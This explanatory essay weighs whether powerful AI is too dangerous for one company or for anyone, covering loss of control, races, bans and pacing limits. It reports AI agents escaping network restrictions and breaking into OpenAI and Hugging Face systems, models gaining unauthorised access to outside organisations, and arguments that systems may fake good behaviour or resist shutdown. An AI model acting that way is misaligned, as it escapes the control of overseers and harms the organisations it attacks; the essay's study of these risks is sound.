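# Is powerful AI too dangerous for one company to control, or for anyone?

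## The argument and the dangers it can rest on

Governments, AI companies and researchers disagree about who should control the most capable AI systems. They often object to one particular holder, such as a private company or a rival state. (A holder is whoever can decide what an AI system does and who may use it.) Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, which builds such systems. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he raised a broader worry, that AI will soon be so capable that "it cannot safely be fully entrusted to either governments or companies".

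That leaves few candidates, but Amodei does not conclude that nobody should have powerful AI. He asks for checks on both governments and companies. Elsewhere in the essay he urges democracies to share advanced chips with one another and deny them to adversaries, which makes sense only if some holders are more dangerous than others. Other people start from a similar worry and conclude that nobody should build the most powerful systems. The two sides disagree about whether "too dangerous for this holder" implies "too dangerous for any holder". Whether it does depends on where the danger comes from.

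### The systems and the harms

The systems in dispute today are frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. A model's behaviour depends on a very large set of learned numbers called weights, and anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model. Some developers keep the weights on their own machines and answer customers' requests from there. Others publish them as open weights, which lets anyone run or alter the model without the developer's consent.

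Some arguments concern superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. No such system exists yet, so claims about it rest on reasoning and on extrapolation from weaker systems.

One kind of harm that comes up constantly is misuse, the deliberate harmful use of a system that does what its user asks. How bad misuse gets depends partly on the offence–defence balance, which is how easy it is to cause harm with a technology compared with preventing that harm with it. Amodei suspects that severe biological risks will be much harder to manage than computer security risks, because attackers have a strong advantage in biology.

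Loss of control is a situation in which an AI system pursues goals its holder did not choose and cannot correct. Some expert definitions are stricter than others. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the UN General Assembly set up, includes any situation in which humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system (*Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*, 2026). In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) reserve the term for cases where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. If a company lost track of a system for a month and then shut it down, that would be loss of control under the panel's definition but not under the stricter one.

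Experts also disagree about how likely the severe version is. Bengio and colleagues report that some find it implausible while others take human extinction seriously as an outcome. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) found weak plausibility and warned policymakers to treat this as a baseline for monitoring, not a ceiling on the risk.

### The argument in steps

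Put plainly, the objection to a particular holder runs like this:

1. The system can do grave harm.
2. If this holder controls the system, that harm is too likely.
3. So this holder should not control the system.

There is decent evidence that frontier models can do grave harm. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies released models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out, through testing, that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Amodei regards Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, as proof that AI-assisted cyberattacks could disrupt banks, critical infrastructure and national security. These examples show that grave harm is possible, which is all the opening premise requires, but not that it is likely.

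The argument depends mostly on its premise about likelihood. "Too likely" implies a limit on acceptable risk, and people who agree about a system's abilities can still disagree about that limit. The argument also relies on the principle, seldom stated, that nobody should control a system if their control makes grave harm too likely. Since that principle already covers everyone, the generalising step comes in premise 2, when someone replaces "this holder" with "any holder". The conclusion then becomes that nobody should control the system. The replacement is sound only if the reason for expecting harm from this holder's control applies to every other holder too.

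### Where the danger comes from

Danger from the system is harm that would follow no matter who held it, mainly because the system would escape its holder's control. In *The Problem*, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) expect human extinction if researchers build superintelligence with anything like the field's current understanding and methods. On their view, a conscientious company would get the same result as a reckless one, so the step from "too dangerous for one company" to "too dangerous for anyone" is valid. Because the claim assumes current methods, it covers everyone who could hold the system now, but not someone who had solved the technical problem.

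Loss of control is the usual route to this kind of danger, but *ASI existential risk* (Nielsen, 2025) argues that the basic problem is the power superintelligence confers, whether humans or out-of-control machines wield it. A system that greatly speeds up science might uncover cheap ways to kill most of humanity, and the methods used to build a system with good safeguards also help other people build one without them. Nielsen accuses many safety researchers of confusing control over a superintelligence with safety from it. His argument depends on the capability spreading. He allows that a single organisation might prevent this by gaining totalitarian dominance, which would be a different kind of disaster.

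Danger from the holder is harm that depends on the holder's aims, competence, security or accountability. For example, a government might want the system for conquest, or a company might guard its weights badly. The step from one dangerous holder to "any holder" is invalid here without a further premise, because one company's poor security does not show that another's is poor. The argument also needs every other available holder to have the same fault or an equally serious one. That may well be true, but the candidates have to be checked, and a single acceptable one would refute it.

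Danger from sole control is harm that arises because one holder has the system and no one else can check that holder. The fear is power concentration, in which so much economic, military or political power gathers in few hands that others can no longer check it. Amodei imagines an automated drone army that carries out unlawful orders which human soldiers might refuse, and he adds that companies have also taken on the powers of states, as the East India Company did. Even a well-meaning holder can make a mistake or hand over to a worse successor, and if the holder is unchecked, nobody can put it right. The argument therefore extends from one company to any unchecked holder, public or private, but not to a holder whom others can stop. It supports the conclusion that nobody should hold powerful AI alone, but not that nobody should hold it at all.

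Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, divide the risks in a similar way, by what is mainly responsible: people who misuse AI, systems that pursue the wrong goals, or wider social processes, among which they include power concentration. Their categories do not match the dangers above exactly. Misuse by a customer, for instance, can happen under any holder that serves the public, so it belongs partly to the holder and partly to the system. Grey and Segerie also warn that most real risks combine several causes. Still, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that a misaligned system, a harmful user, a failing organisation and a competitive race need not have the same causes or call for the same safeguards. The distinctions matter for evidence, because proof that one company is careless is poor evidence that superintelligence would escape everyone's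 control.

People can disagree about which danger an actual event showed. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) recount in *Who Can Say No?* that between May and July 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision) got past network restrictions during training and security tests inside OpenAI. The agents compromised parts of OpenAI's systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No human directed the individual steps. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI accepted that the immediate lesson was neglect of basic cybersecurity, but it was more concerned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals and conceal their actions. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, blamed OpenAI, arguing that developers who give agents a fixed goal,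 remove the legitimate options and leave the rules unenforced should expect harmful shortcuts.

If Tucker and colleagues are right, the incident counts against OpenAI but not necessarily against a more careful holder, whereas the panel's graver concern, if correct, applies to anyone who trains agents in the current way. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that Anthropic then scanned roughly 141,000 of its own test transcripts and found three incidents, later four, in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. This makes it harder to believe that OpenAI was uniquely careless, but it does not settle the dispute, because two competing companies may share a fault that a different kind of holder would lack.

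### An example with numbers

Invented figures can show how these dangers combine. Suppose a society will accept at most a 5% chance of grave harm from a system, and two candidates want to hold it. A careless holder would add six percentage points to the system's own danger, and a careful holder would add one.

| Danger from the system | Total with the careless holder | Total with the careful holder | Who stays within the 5% limit |
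|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7% | 2% | The careful holder |
| 8% | 14% | 9% | Nobody |

With a system danger of 1%, the argument against the careless holder succeeds and the generalising step fails. With a system danger of 8%, there is no need to investigate the candidates at all, because even a perfect holder, who added nothing, would be over the limit. (Simple addition slightly overstates the totals if the causes are independent: 1% and 6% then combine to 6.94%. Nothing here turns on the difference.)

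This assumes that the 8% is a part of the risk that no holder can remove. Many disputes about "the system" are really about that assumption, because the two sides disagree on whether good engineering would lower the figure.

There is also no sharp border between the two rows. At a system danger of 4.5%, the careful holder brings the total to 5.5% and fails, but a holder who added only 0.4 points would pass. As the system becomes more dangerous, fewer holders qualify, until none do. Amodei expects systems to move in this direction. He would regulate present frontier models roughly as governments regulate aircraft, but he thinks the most powerful systems may, perhaps soon, look more like weaponizable nuclear material.

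Suppose the system danger is again 1%, and sole, unchecked control adds five percentage points for any holder. The careful holder now reaches 7% and fails. An outside check that removed those five points would bring the total back to 2%. With the same check, the careless holder would drop from 12% to 7% and still fail, unless the check also made that holder more careful, as a good one might. These figures are for one holder at a time; several holders at once would each add their own chance of harm.

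### What "control" covers

So far "control" has meant being in charge of a system, but the word also has a technical meaning. Rosenbacke and colleagues distinguish technical control, which is whether anyone can monitor, constrain or stop a system, from institutional control, which is whether identifiable people have the information, authority, independence and time to decide to do so. Arguments about who, if anyone, should control powerful AI are mostly about institutional control, but they assume some technical control, since a company that cannot stop its system is hardly in charge of it.

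Being in charge can itself mean at least five things:

- Building the system. The OpenAI agents did their damage during internal training and testing, so building can be dangerous even if the developer never sells or publishes anything.
- Possessing a copy of the weights. An owner who never runs the model still has to keep thieves away from it.
- Using the system, which means setting it tasks. Most users of frontier models never have the weights.
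- Releasing the weights to the public. The developer cannot call the copies back. Nielsen cites the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who found that a few hundred dollars of retraining made an open model far more helpful for producing pandemic agents. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, lists the release of catastrophically dangerous models among the developments that could leave governments unable to restrain AI later, even if they wanted to.
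- Deciding who gets access. A government with legal power to block a model's release has this kind of control, although it may neither have built the model nor possess a copy.

An organisation can be fit for one of these roles and unfit for another. A hospital with weak computer security is a bad place to store a frontier model's weights but may be an excellent user of the model. The generalising step can likewise work for one role and fail for another. If almost anyone could use a certain model to start a pandemic, no developer, however responsible, should release its weights, but it does not follow that no developer should possess them.

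### Too dangerous compared with whom

Barring one holder from controlling a system usually passes control to someone else rather than eliminating the system. Rosenbacke and colleagues make a similar point about AI companies. A company that stopped alone might fall years behind its rivals, whose systems would be as dangerous as before. Bengio and colleagues use the term "marginal risk" for the risk that releasing a model adds to what existing models and other technologies already pose. The danger of a holder can likewise be compared with the danger of whoever would otherwise have control.

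The careless holder's total risk is 7%, of which 1% comes from the system itself. If barring that holder puts the careful one in charge, the risk falls to 2%. If the system goes instead to a third party who would add nine points, the risk rises to 10%. In that case, someone who applies the 5% limit strictly will reject both the careless holder and the third party, while someone who only compares the two will reluctantly back the careless holder. Rejecting both is better if someone can stop every candidate from building or obtaining the system.

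Non-proliferation, the policy of stopping a dangerous technology from spreading to new holders while existing holders keep it, rests on a comparison of this kind. Its defenders can accept that the existing holders are unsafe, but they must believe that newcomers would add more danger than they would remove by acting as a check on those holders. With a system danger of 8%, replacing the careless holder with the careful one cuts the risk from 14% to 9%, which is worth doing but still leaves the risk well over the limit.

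## The case for denying it to everyone

Some people think superintelligence is so dangerous in itself that no choice of who controls it could bring the risk within reasonable limits. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group in California, present the starkest form of this view in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

### Why the builder would not matter

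Yudkowsky and Soares begin with how developers make modern AI. Engineers write a training procedure that repeatedly adjusts a model's weights until its outputs score well. They do not write the model's goals into it, and nobody can read those goals off the resulting numbers. High scores show that the model does well on its training tasks, but many different aims would produce the same scores, and training has no direct way to pick out the one the developers wanted. A mismatch may do little harm in a weak system, but Yudkowsky and Soares think that in a superintelligence it would be fatal and leave no chance to try again, because almost any aim gives a capable system reasons to gather resources and to stop people from switching it off.

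None of these steps depends on who the builder is or what the builder wants. Yudkowsky and Soares write in *Workable Plans Will Involve Telling AI Companies "No"*, on the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* site, that if OpenAI shut down, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, the Chinese company DeepSeek or somebody else would destroy the world instead. They think, with low confidence, that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has kept his word better than the other heads of leading AI companies, but they still advise policymakers to give none of these leaders, including Hassabis, any sway.

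Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, makes a similar technical argument in *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?*, a chapter of *Keep the Future Human*. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work.) He writes that developers can reward a system for saying the right things but have no way, even in theory, to make it reliably care about those things. He compares such a system to a psychopath who knows how people expect him to behave and can act the part when it suits him. Aguirre grants that somebody might conceivably make such a system fully obedient, but he argues that nobody knows how to do it now.

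The weakest step in this argument is the expectation that training will produce the wrong aims. Training does not guarantee the right aims, but this is far from showing that the wrong ones are nearly certain. With more time and better tests, whoever controls the AI might also catch a mismatch while the system is still weak enough to correct. Experiments on current models are relevant, though none involves a superintelligence.

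The case for denying the system to everyone can survive a good deal of this doubt, since it requires only that the best available holder still exceeds the acceptable risk. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes here for himself, gives some useful illustrative figures. In the tenth essay of his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, Carlsmith imagines two countries that could each rush to build superintelligence:

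| What happens | Chance of extinction | Who shapes the world if humanity survives |
|---|---|---|
| Your country builds it first | 50% | Your country |
| Your rival builds it first | 60% | Your rival |
| Neither country rushes | 10% | Something in between |

Who builds the AI changes the chance of extinction by ten percentage points here, while whether they rush changes it by at least forty. Someone who accepted these figures could agree that one country was safer than the other and still conclude that neither should go ahead yet. Carlsmith does not go as far as Yudkowsky and Soares. He wants the world to have the option of slowing down, and he thinks technical work on safety is still well worth doing.

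### How a race defeats its own purpose

A common reply is that a rival will build superintelligence anyway, so a democracy should build it first. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) try to refute this reply using only its own assumptions. They take no position on whether those assumptions are true or on how likely loss of control is.

The case for racing depends on two beliefs. The first is that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage. The leap in capability would have to be sudden, because rivals could match or interrupt a gradual one. The leap would also have to defeat nuclear deterrence, or the losing state could still threaten to retaliate. The second belief is that states understand all this and act above all to survive.

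Suppose the United States is close to success. If both beliefs are right, China and Russia are watching a project that will soon leave them defenceless. They have a strong reason to attack the data centres and chip factories first, perhaps with cyberattacks or conventional weapons, in the hope of keeping the war limited. Katzke and Futerman consider three ways in which the United States might avoid this:

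- Its rivals might not realise what superintelligence would mean. But then they are not racing, and the United States has no reason to race either.
- It might keep the project secret. Energy use, supply chains and the movements of researchers would probably give the project away.
- Its rivals might hold back because they expected to win. That implies a very close race, in which the leader has no time to spare for safety.

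Better security does not solve the problem. If China can steal the weights or the research, the American lead shrinks or disappears. If China cannot steal them, it has more reason to attack.

Even without a war, a system that could overpower the armies of great powers would be the worst kind to lose control of. The sudden leap in capability also makes loss of control more likely, because methods that worked on weaker systems may fail on a far stronger one, and developers would have very little time to invent new ones. Competition adds to the risk by drawing people and computing power away from safety research.

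If the developers do keep control, a company, project leader or security agency whose system could defeat foreign armies would also have a decisive advantage over everyone else in the country, which would make a coup far more likely to succeed. Katzke and Futerman add that a race would force the project to move fast and in secret, without public input. Liberal democracy, which the race was meant to defend, would then depend on the goodwill and competence of a few people.

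Katzke and Futerman think a trust dilemma is a better model of racing than a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, which is why many people conclude that racing is foolish but inevitable. In Katzke and Futerman's illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their table seems to swap these last two payoffs, but their text makes the intended order clear.) Each state therefore does best by doing what it expects the other to do. Holding back gets it 10 instead of 2 if the other holds back, and racing gets it 1 instead of 0 if the other races.

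The outcome therefore depends on how much the rivals trust each other. In another of their examples, the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence and a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States does not. It considers a Chinese superintelligence just as bad as losing control, so it builds. If inspections lowered the 20% to 5%, the same reasoning would lead it to wait.

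The result is sensitive to how much each side dreads the other's victory. Take Carlsmith's figures, and give extinction a value of 0, a world led by your own country a value of 1 and a world led by your rival a value of *v*. Suppose the in-between world is worth the average of the last two, (1 + *v*)/2. If your rival holds back, then:

- rushing is worth 0.5 × 1 = 0.5;
- holding back is worth 0.9 × (1 + *v*)/2.

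Holding back is better only if *v* is above 1/9. A country that regards its rival's victory as no better than extinction would rush even if it fully trusted the rival to wait, which would turn the trust dilemma back into a prisoner's dilemma. In Carlsmith's in-between world, superintelligence eventually arrives. If both countries instead gave it up for good and kept their present independence, holding back might be worth as much as 0.9, and even the most fearful country would prefer it to rushing. On these assumptions, a lasting ban is easier for enemies to accept than a slowdown, because under a slowdown each still worries about who wins.

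*The Manhattan Trap* seriously weakens the idea that one country can make itself safe by winning the race. It is less persuasive against someone who expects a gradual advantage or wants superintelligence for commercial reasons. Carlsmith also points out that a government that did not believe in loss of control might rush regardless of what others did. The three dangers also don't rule out every holder. A joint project that included China would remove much of the motive for an attack, and several governments could watch one another. The argument excludes that project too only if loss of control is likely even without a race.

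### Power that passes to the system

Aguirre begins with a dilemma much like Katzke and Futerman's. If a country or company is about to build self-improving AI, everyone else will expect the AI either to be out of control and threaten everyone, or to be under control and threaten the builder's adversaries. He concludes that no existing institution could do the work without inviting attack. He mentions proposals for a multilateral laboratory, sometimes called a "CERN for AI" after the European physics centre, but sees no sign that one is coming.

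Aguirre has a further argument that would apply even to such a laboratory. He thinks superintelligence would take power away from the people racing to build it, who assume it will give them power. In the subtitle of his later essay *Control Inversion*, he writes that such systems "would absorb power, not grant it".

In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre asks the reader to imagine being the chief executive of a company in which everyone else works a hundred times faster. The executive could not follow what the staff were doing and would have to accept their results and advice. The advice would usually be good, and competitors would be taking similar advice, so an executive who insisted on understanding each decision would fall behind. Eventually the executive's job would consist of clicking "yes, go ahead". Humans could lose control this way without any machine rebelling, although Aguirre expects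 that some machines would also seize power.

With superintelligence the gap would be much wider. Aguirre compares a person in charge of one to a fern in charge of General Motors. Even if the bylaws required the company to do what the fern wanted, the company acts so much faster and in so many more ways that the fern's "control" would mean nothing. He uses the same analogy for AI companies' hope that each generation of AI will help align the next, or give it the goals its developers intend. The fern charms a six-year-old, who writes instructions for a seven-year-old, and so on up to the company's chief executive. Each step may seem to work, but the company's actions would ultimately depend on how much its leaders happen to care about ferns.

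If Aguirre is right, no country would lead the world that the race produces. The American government would lose control of the United States to AI, and the Chinese Communist Party would lose control of China. Rushing would therefore no longer be worth 0.5 to anyone in the calculation above, and even a government that cared only about its own power would have a reason to hold back.

The analogy does not prove that control is impossible. Aguirre supports it with Ashby's law of requisite variety, which, as he roughly states it, requires a controller to have as many knobs and dials as the system has degrees of freedom. But people often need to control only the few outcomes they care about. A taxi passenger can choose the destination without matching the driver's skill because the driver is willing to go there. Whether a superintelligence would be willing to do what people ask is the alignment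 problem again. Aguirre says only that the impossibility of control "approaches a mathematical fact", and in a footnote he hopes that some system built by quite different methods might have provable safety properties.

He also allows that AI at about the level of human experts might be manageable, though he doubts progress would stop there. So the argument that nobody could control the system is strongest for superintelligence and weaker for systems closer to human ability. It gives little support to taking today's models away from everyone.

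### Who would enforce a ban

To enforce a ban, someone has to track the chips, inspect the data centres and stop forbidden training runs, by force if necessary. Anyone who could do this worldwide would have enormous power, and it seems inconsistent to say nobody is fit to hold one overwhelming power while giving the enforcer another.

Yudkowsky and Soares reply in *Isn't this handing too much power to governments?*, also on the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* site. They write that governments already have the power to ban dangerous technologies and have used it against chemical weapons, so one more ban would add very little to that power. They argue that the ban would not have to be very invasive, since cutting-edge AI currently requires extraordinary numbers of specialised chips and huge amounts of electricity. The treaties they want would forbid governments as well as companies from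 building superintelligence.

Yudkowsky and Soares's point about governments is a largely convincing reply to the charge of inconsistency for a ban within a single country. An enforcer under such a treaty controls chips and buildings and never has a superintelligence. Courts, legislatures and other states have some experience of checking inspectors and police, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares object to superintelligence on the grounds that nobody could correct it.

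A worldwide ban would be hard to enforce because, as Carlsmith points out, no body does for the world what a national government does for its own territory. He doubts that a world government would be desirable, even if it greatly reduced the risk from AI, because it would bring dangers of its own. Without one, a ban would depend on treaties, inspectors, export controls and the threat of retaliation, which can work among states that want the ban. If a nuclear-armed state refused to join, the others would have to tolerate its project or coerce it, and coercion could start the kind of war that Katzke and Futerman hope to prevent.

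An enforcer has to be more intrusive when the forbidden work is harder to spot. Katzke and Futerman expect a superintelligence project to be easy to distinguish from civilian AI. By late 2026 this looked doubtful, because the companies that discussed building superintelligence were also selling AI to the public. According to *Anthropic回应AI限速设想*, from the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed on 4 December that most of the Claude models the company had released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and many took far fewer. Some of those models had advanced the frontier. Kaplan still thinks computing power may be the most important resource in AI research, so controls on chips could be very effective. But if smaller training runs are enough to advance the frontier, inspectors have more places to search.

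Yudkowsky and Soares warn that in ten years people might be able to do meaningful AI development on a laptop. They would prevent this by restricting further improvements to chips and algorithms. That ban would be much wider than one on a few giant training runs, because it would cover ideas as well as machines.

A ban would also have to settle whether to allow exceptions for research. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it would be "done safely and controllably". More than 50,000 people had signed by the time the AI Safety Newsletter reported on it. Scientists may find it hard to reach that consensus without experimenting on increasingly capable systems, and somebody would have to decide which laboratories could run the experiments. Carlsmith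 worries that international restraint of this kind would concentrate power and centralise AI development. A ban without exceptions would avoid creating a privileged laboratory, but it would make the conditions for lifting it harder to meet.

Even a perfectly enforced ban would favor the rich over the poor, because it would deny everyone the same future system while leaving today's leaders with their money, chips and weapons.

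### Common limits without a ban

In 2026, many people inside the AI companies began asking for common limits on how fast, or how far, developers could go. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* traces the change through that summer. On 4 June, Anthropic became the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. A week later, more than 1,200 employees of the leading companies, including senior executives, published a petition called "Pacing the Frontier".

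The signatories of the open letter that thezvi reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not ask for a pause. Nolan (2026) explains in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the tools would be for use if a slowdown became necessary. The signatories went to a government because every company and country faces intense pressure not to slow down alone. Amodei signed, but The Decoder found that the signatories disagreed among themselves.

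Axios describes the companies' position as a prisoner's dilemma. That may be too pessimistic about states, if Katzke and Futerman are right, but it could fit companies fairly well. A company that kept going while its rivals paused could win their customers, and most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on other people. Reassurance alone would then not be enough, and a limit would need penalties. American companies and policymakers also fear that China would take the lead if the United States slowed down alone.

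On 30 November, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, made a more specific proposal in *People must remain in control of the future*. They want all developers to agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved, and a developer would have to show adequate safeguards before crossing each one, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. Their reasoning is close to Aguirre's. They write that even perfectly aligned AI "may also be beyond our control" if it is vastly beyond human understanding, as quoted by Faisal (2026) in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*. They still consider it imperative to build smarter AI, and they credit commercial competition with helping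 to prevent a concentration of power.

This proposal would deny systems above a threshold to everyone, including OpenAI, until somebody could show they were safe. Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. If each company judged its own safeguards, safety would again depend on how honest and careful that company was.

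They do suggest a yardstick, called perplexity. It measures how well a language model predicts the next piece of a text, which is what modern models learn to do in pretraining, the first stage of their training. If a model gives probability *p* to the piece that actually comes next, its loss on that piece is −ln *p*, and perplexity is *e* raised to the average loss. A model that always gave the correct piece a probability of one in ten would have a perplexity of 10. If that probability rose to one in five, its perplexity would fall to 5, so lower scores are better. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had proposed earlier in November that developers commit to limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached an agreed milestone.

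Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea on 4 December and published Anthropic's loss figures in response. He shares the aim of preventing AI from improving itself without human oversight, but he thinks loss has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. The first is that it misses everything a model gains after pretraining. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, developers reward a model for solving problems, writing code and behaving well. 凤凰网 reports his figures for several OpenAI models, using Anthropic's composite capability score. GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but GPT-4o scored 127 and o1 scored 142.5. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137, against 149 for o3. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

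Kaplan also thinks companies could evade the limit with almost no downside by changing their training so that the loss looked worse while the model stayed just as capable. He expects that a limit on pretraining alone would push companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to give models unintended behaviour. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) includes another point from Anthropic's post, that companies could spend the waiting time finding better ways to train models.

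Pachocki had himself listed progress outside pretraining as a problem, so this is partly a dispute about emphasis. The most useful outside assessment, *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026), shows how easy the crudest cheating would be. A model that never produced the letter Z could still be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite because it would give every Z a probability of zero. Auditors would catch that trick but might miss subtler ones. Larsen and colleagues also worry that companies would accumulate unused improvements to their training methods, which a thief could take or a company that broke the agreement could use to catch up very quickly. They would still adopt the limit if a reasonable third party judged compliance, because it would give people more time and others could improve it later.

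Kaplan would instead track a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, would restrict the computing power that companies spend on making AI more capable, but not what they spend on safety research and serving customers. They would keep customers' access partly because it spreads both power and information about what the models can do.

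All these measures need someone outside the company to check the numbers. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to embed evaluators from several independent organisations and give them access comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams. A limit on every developer would require similar access at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the leading Chinese companies.

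## The case for trusting some holders more than others

Many people who build frontier models agree that AI could end in catastrophe, but they build it anyway. They think the danger depends heavily on who is in charge. They argue that if somebody is going to build powerful AI regardless, it should be somebody careful, or at least somebody who answers to voters.

The argument has two versions. One favours careful developers over careless ones, and the other favours democracies over autocracies. The same people often hold both, but developers can be careful or careless under either kind of government, so each version needs its own evidence.

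### Careful developers

On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman emailed Elon Musk to say that humanity almost certainly could not stop itself from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first", though he did not say why. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* reproduces the email, which came out in Musk's later lawsuit against Altman. Altman proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" in which a nonprofit would hold the technology on behalf of the world. A month later he suggested a board of five, including himself, Musk and Bill Gates, who would decide how to use the technology whenever it was not obvious what would be best for the world. Musk agreed to all of it, and the project became OpenAI.

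By 2018 the founders had made this OpenAI's stated policy. In its Charter, OpenAI argued that it had to be at the cutting edge of AI because safety advocacy alone would not be enough. It also made the unusual promise to stop competing with, and start helping, any other "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years. The promise fits the argument, because someone who wants a careful developer to lead should be willing to give way to another careful developer.

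Anthropic's founding team included people who had led the training of GPT-3 at OpenAI. The company's case, set out in *Core views on AI safety* (2023), rests largely on what safety research requires. Anthropic expected many of the worst problems to appear only in systems near human level. Some safety methods work only on large models, and if such models turn out to be very dangerous, researchers will probably need them to prove it. Anthropic admitted that this creates a difficult trade-off, since safety research can also speed up the release of dangerous systems. It trained its first Claude model in the spring of 2022 but did not release it until the gap between Claude and publicly available models had narrowed.

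The research argument supports giving safety researchers access to frontier models, but it does not show that they need a frontier company of their own, because a company could grant that access to outsiders. Anthropic answers that someone also has to put safety research into real products quickly. *Claude's Constitution*, which describes how Anthropic wants its models to behave, gives a further reason. It calls the company "a calculated bet" because, if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave it to others.

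In 2023, Anthropic described a pessimistic scenario in which nobody, however careful, can control a system much more capable than people. In that case, it wrote, "we must not develop or deploy very advanced AI systems", and its own job would be to gather the evidence and warn others. So Anthropic accepts that powerful AI would be too dangerous for anyone if this scenario were true. But it is hard to know whether it is true because, as Anthropic also warned, a pessimistic scenario might look like an optimistic one until very powerful systems exist.

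### Democracies

After an international AI summit in Paris in February 2025, Anthropic called for democracies to lead in AI and for the world to prevent authoritarian countries from using it to gain global military dominance. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei explains why he thinks the lead matters so much by imagining a data centre that does the work of 100 million geniuses, with 10 million each on military strategy, weapons research, intelligence and so on. He suggests that a country three years behind could be like medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. He also fears that AI could make autocratic repression permanent.

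His plan is a coalition of democracies that would freely share advanced chips and the machines that make them with one another, and cooperate to keep both from adversaries. Members would coordinate their safety rules, help each other track terrorists who try to build biological weapons with AI, and share the economic benefits. They would also defend one another, pooling intelligence and making sure they had enough AI-driven cyberdefences, drones and computing power.

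Members would have to reject AI-powered repression and adopt protections for their citizens similar to those Amodei recommends for the United States. These include a ban on using fully autonomous weapons at home and a right for anyone facing government action to use AI at least as capable as the government's. Each country would otherwise keep full authority over its own affairs.

Amodei would start with countries that already share these values and gradually admit others willing to meet the standards. Outsiders could earn access by changing how they govern, which ordinary non-proliferation does not offer. Over time, he would make membership more attractive and staying outside harder, until "ideally, the entire world" had joined. If some regimes refused, he thinks the coalition would still be in the best position to contain and outcompete them.

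### What both versions assume

Neither version works unless four things are true:

- The favoured holders are substantially less dangerous than the alternatives.
- People can tell who they are in advance.
- The favoured holders stay that way once they have power.
- Their attempt to lead does not cause a race that does more harm than their leadership prevents.

In the invented figures used earlier, the total risk was 7% with a careless holder in charge and 2% with a careful one. Suppose the careless developer will lead unless the careful one competes, and that competing gives the careful developer an even chance of leading. Competing then lowers the average risk to 4.5%, but it also makes everyone hurry. The careful developer should compete only if hurrying adds less than 2.5 percentage points to the risk.

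Now suppose there is only a 60% chance that the developer is as careful as it believes, and that otherwise it is as careless as its rival. The risk under its leadership is then 0.6 × 2% + 0.4 × 7% = 4%, and the average risk if it competes is 5.5%. It should now compete only if hurrying adds less than 1.5 percentage points of risk, compared with 2.5 if it were certain to be as careful as it believes.

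Even at 5.5%, the risk would be over the 5% limit. Someone can therefore think both that Anthropic is right to compete and that nobody should be building these systems yet.

### Promises under competition

OpenAI's promise to step aside is missing from the new list of principles that Altman (2026) set out in *Our principles* in April 2026. Euronews (2026) reported that the company would no longer give way to a safer competitor. Altman wrote that "No AI lab can ensure a good future alone" and that there would be periods when OpenAI needed to work with governments and other developers on serious safety problems before going further. That may be sensible, but it does not specify what would trigger such a period or commit OpenAI to letting anyone else win.

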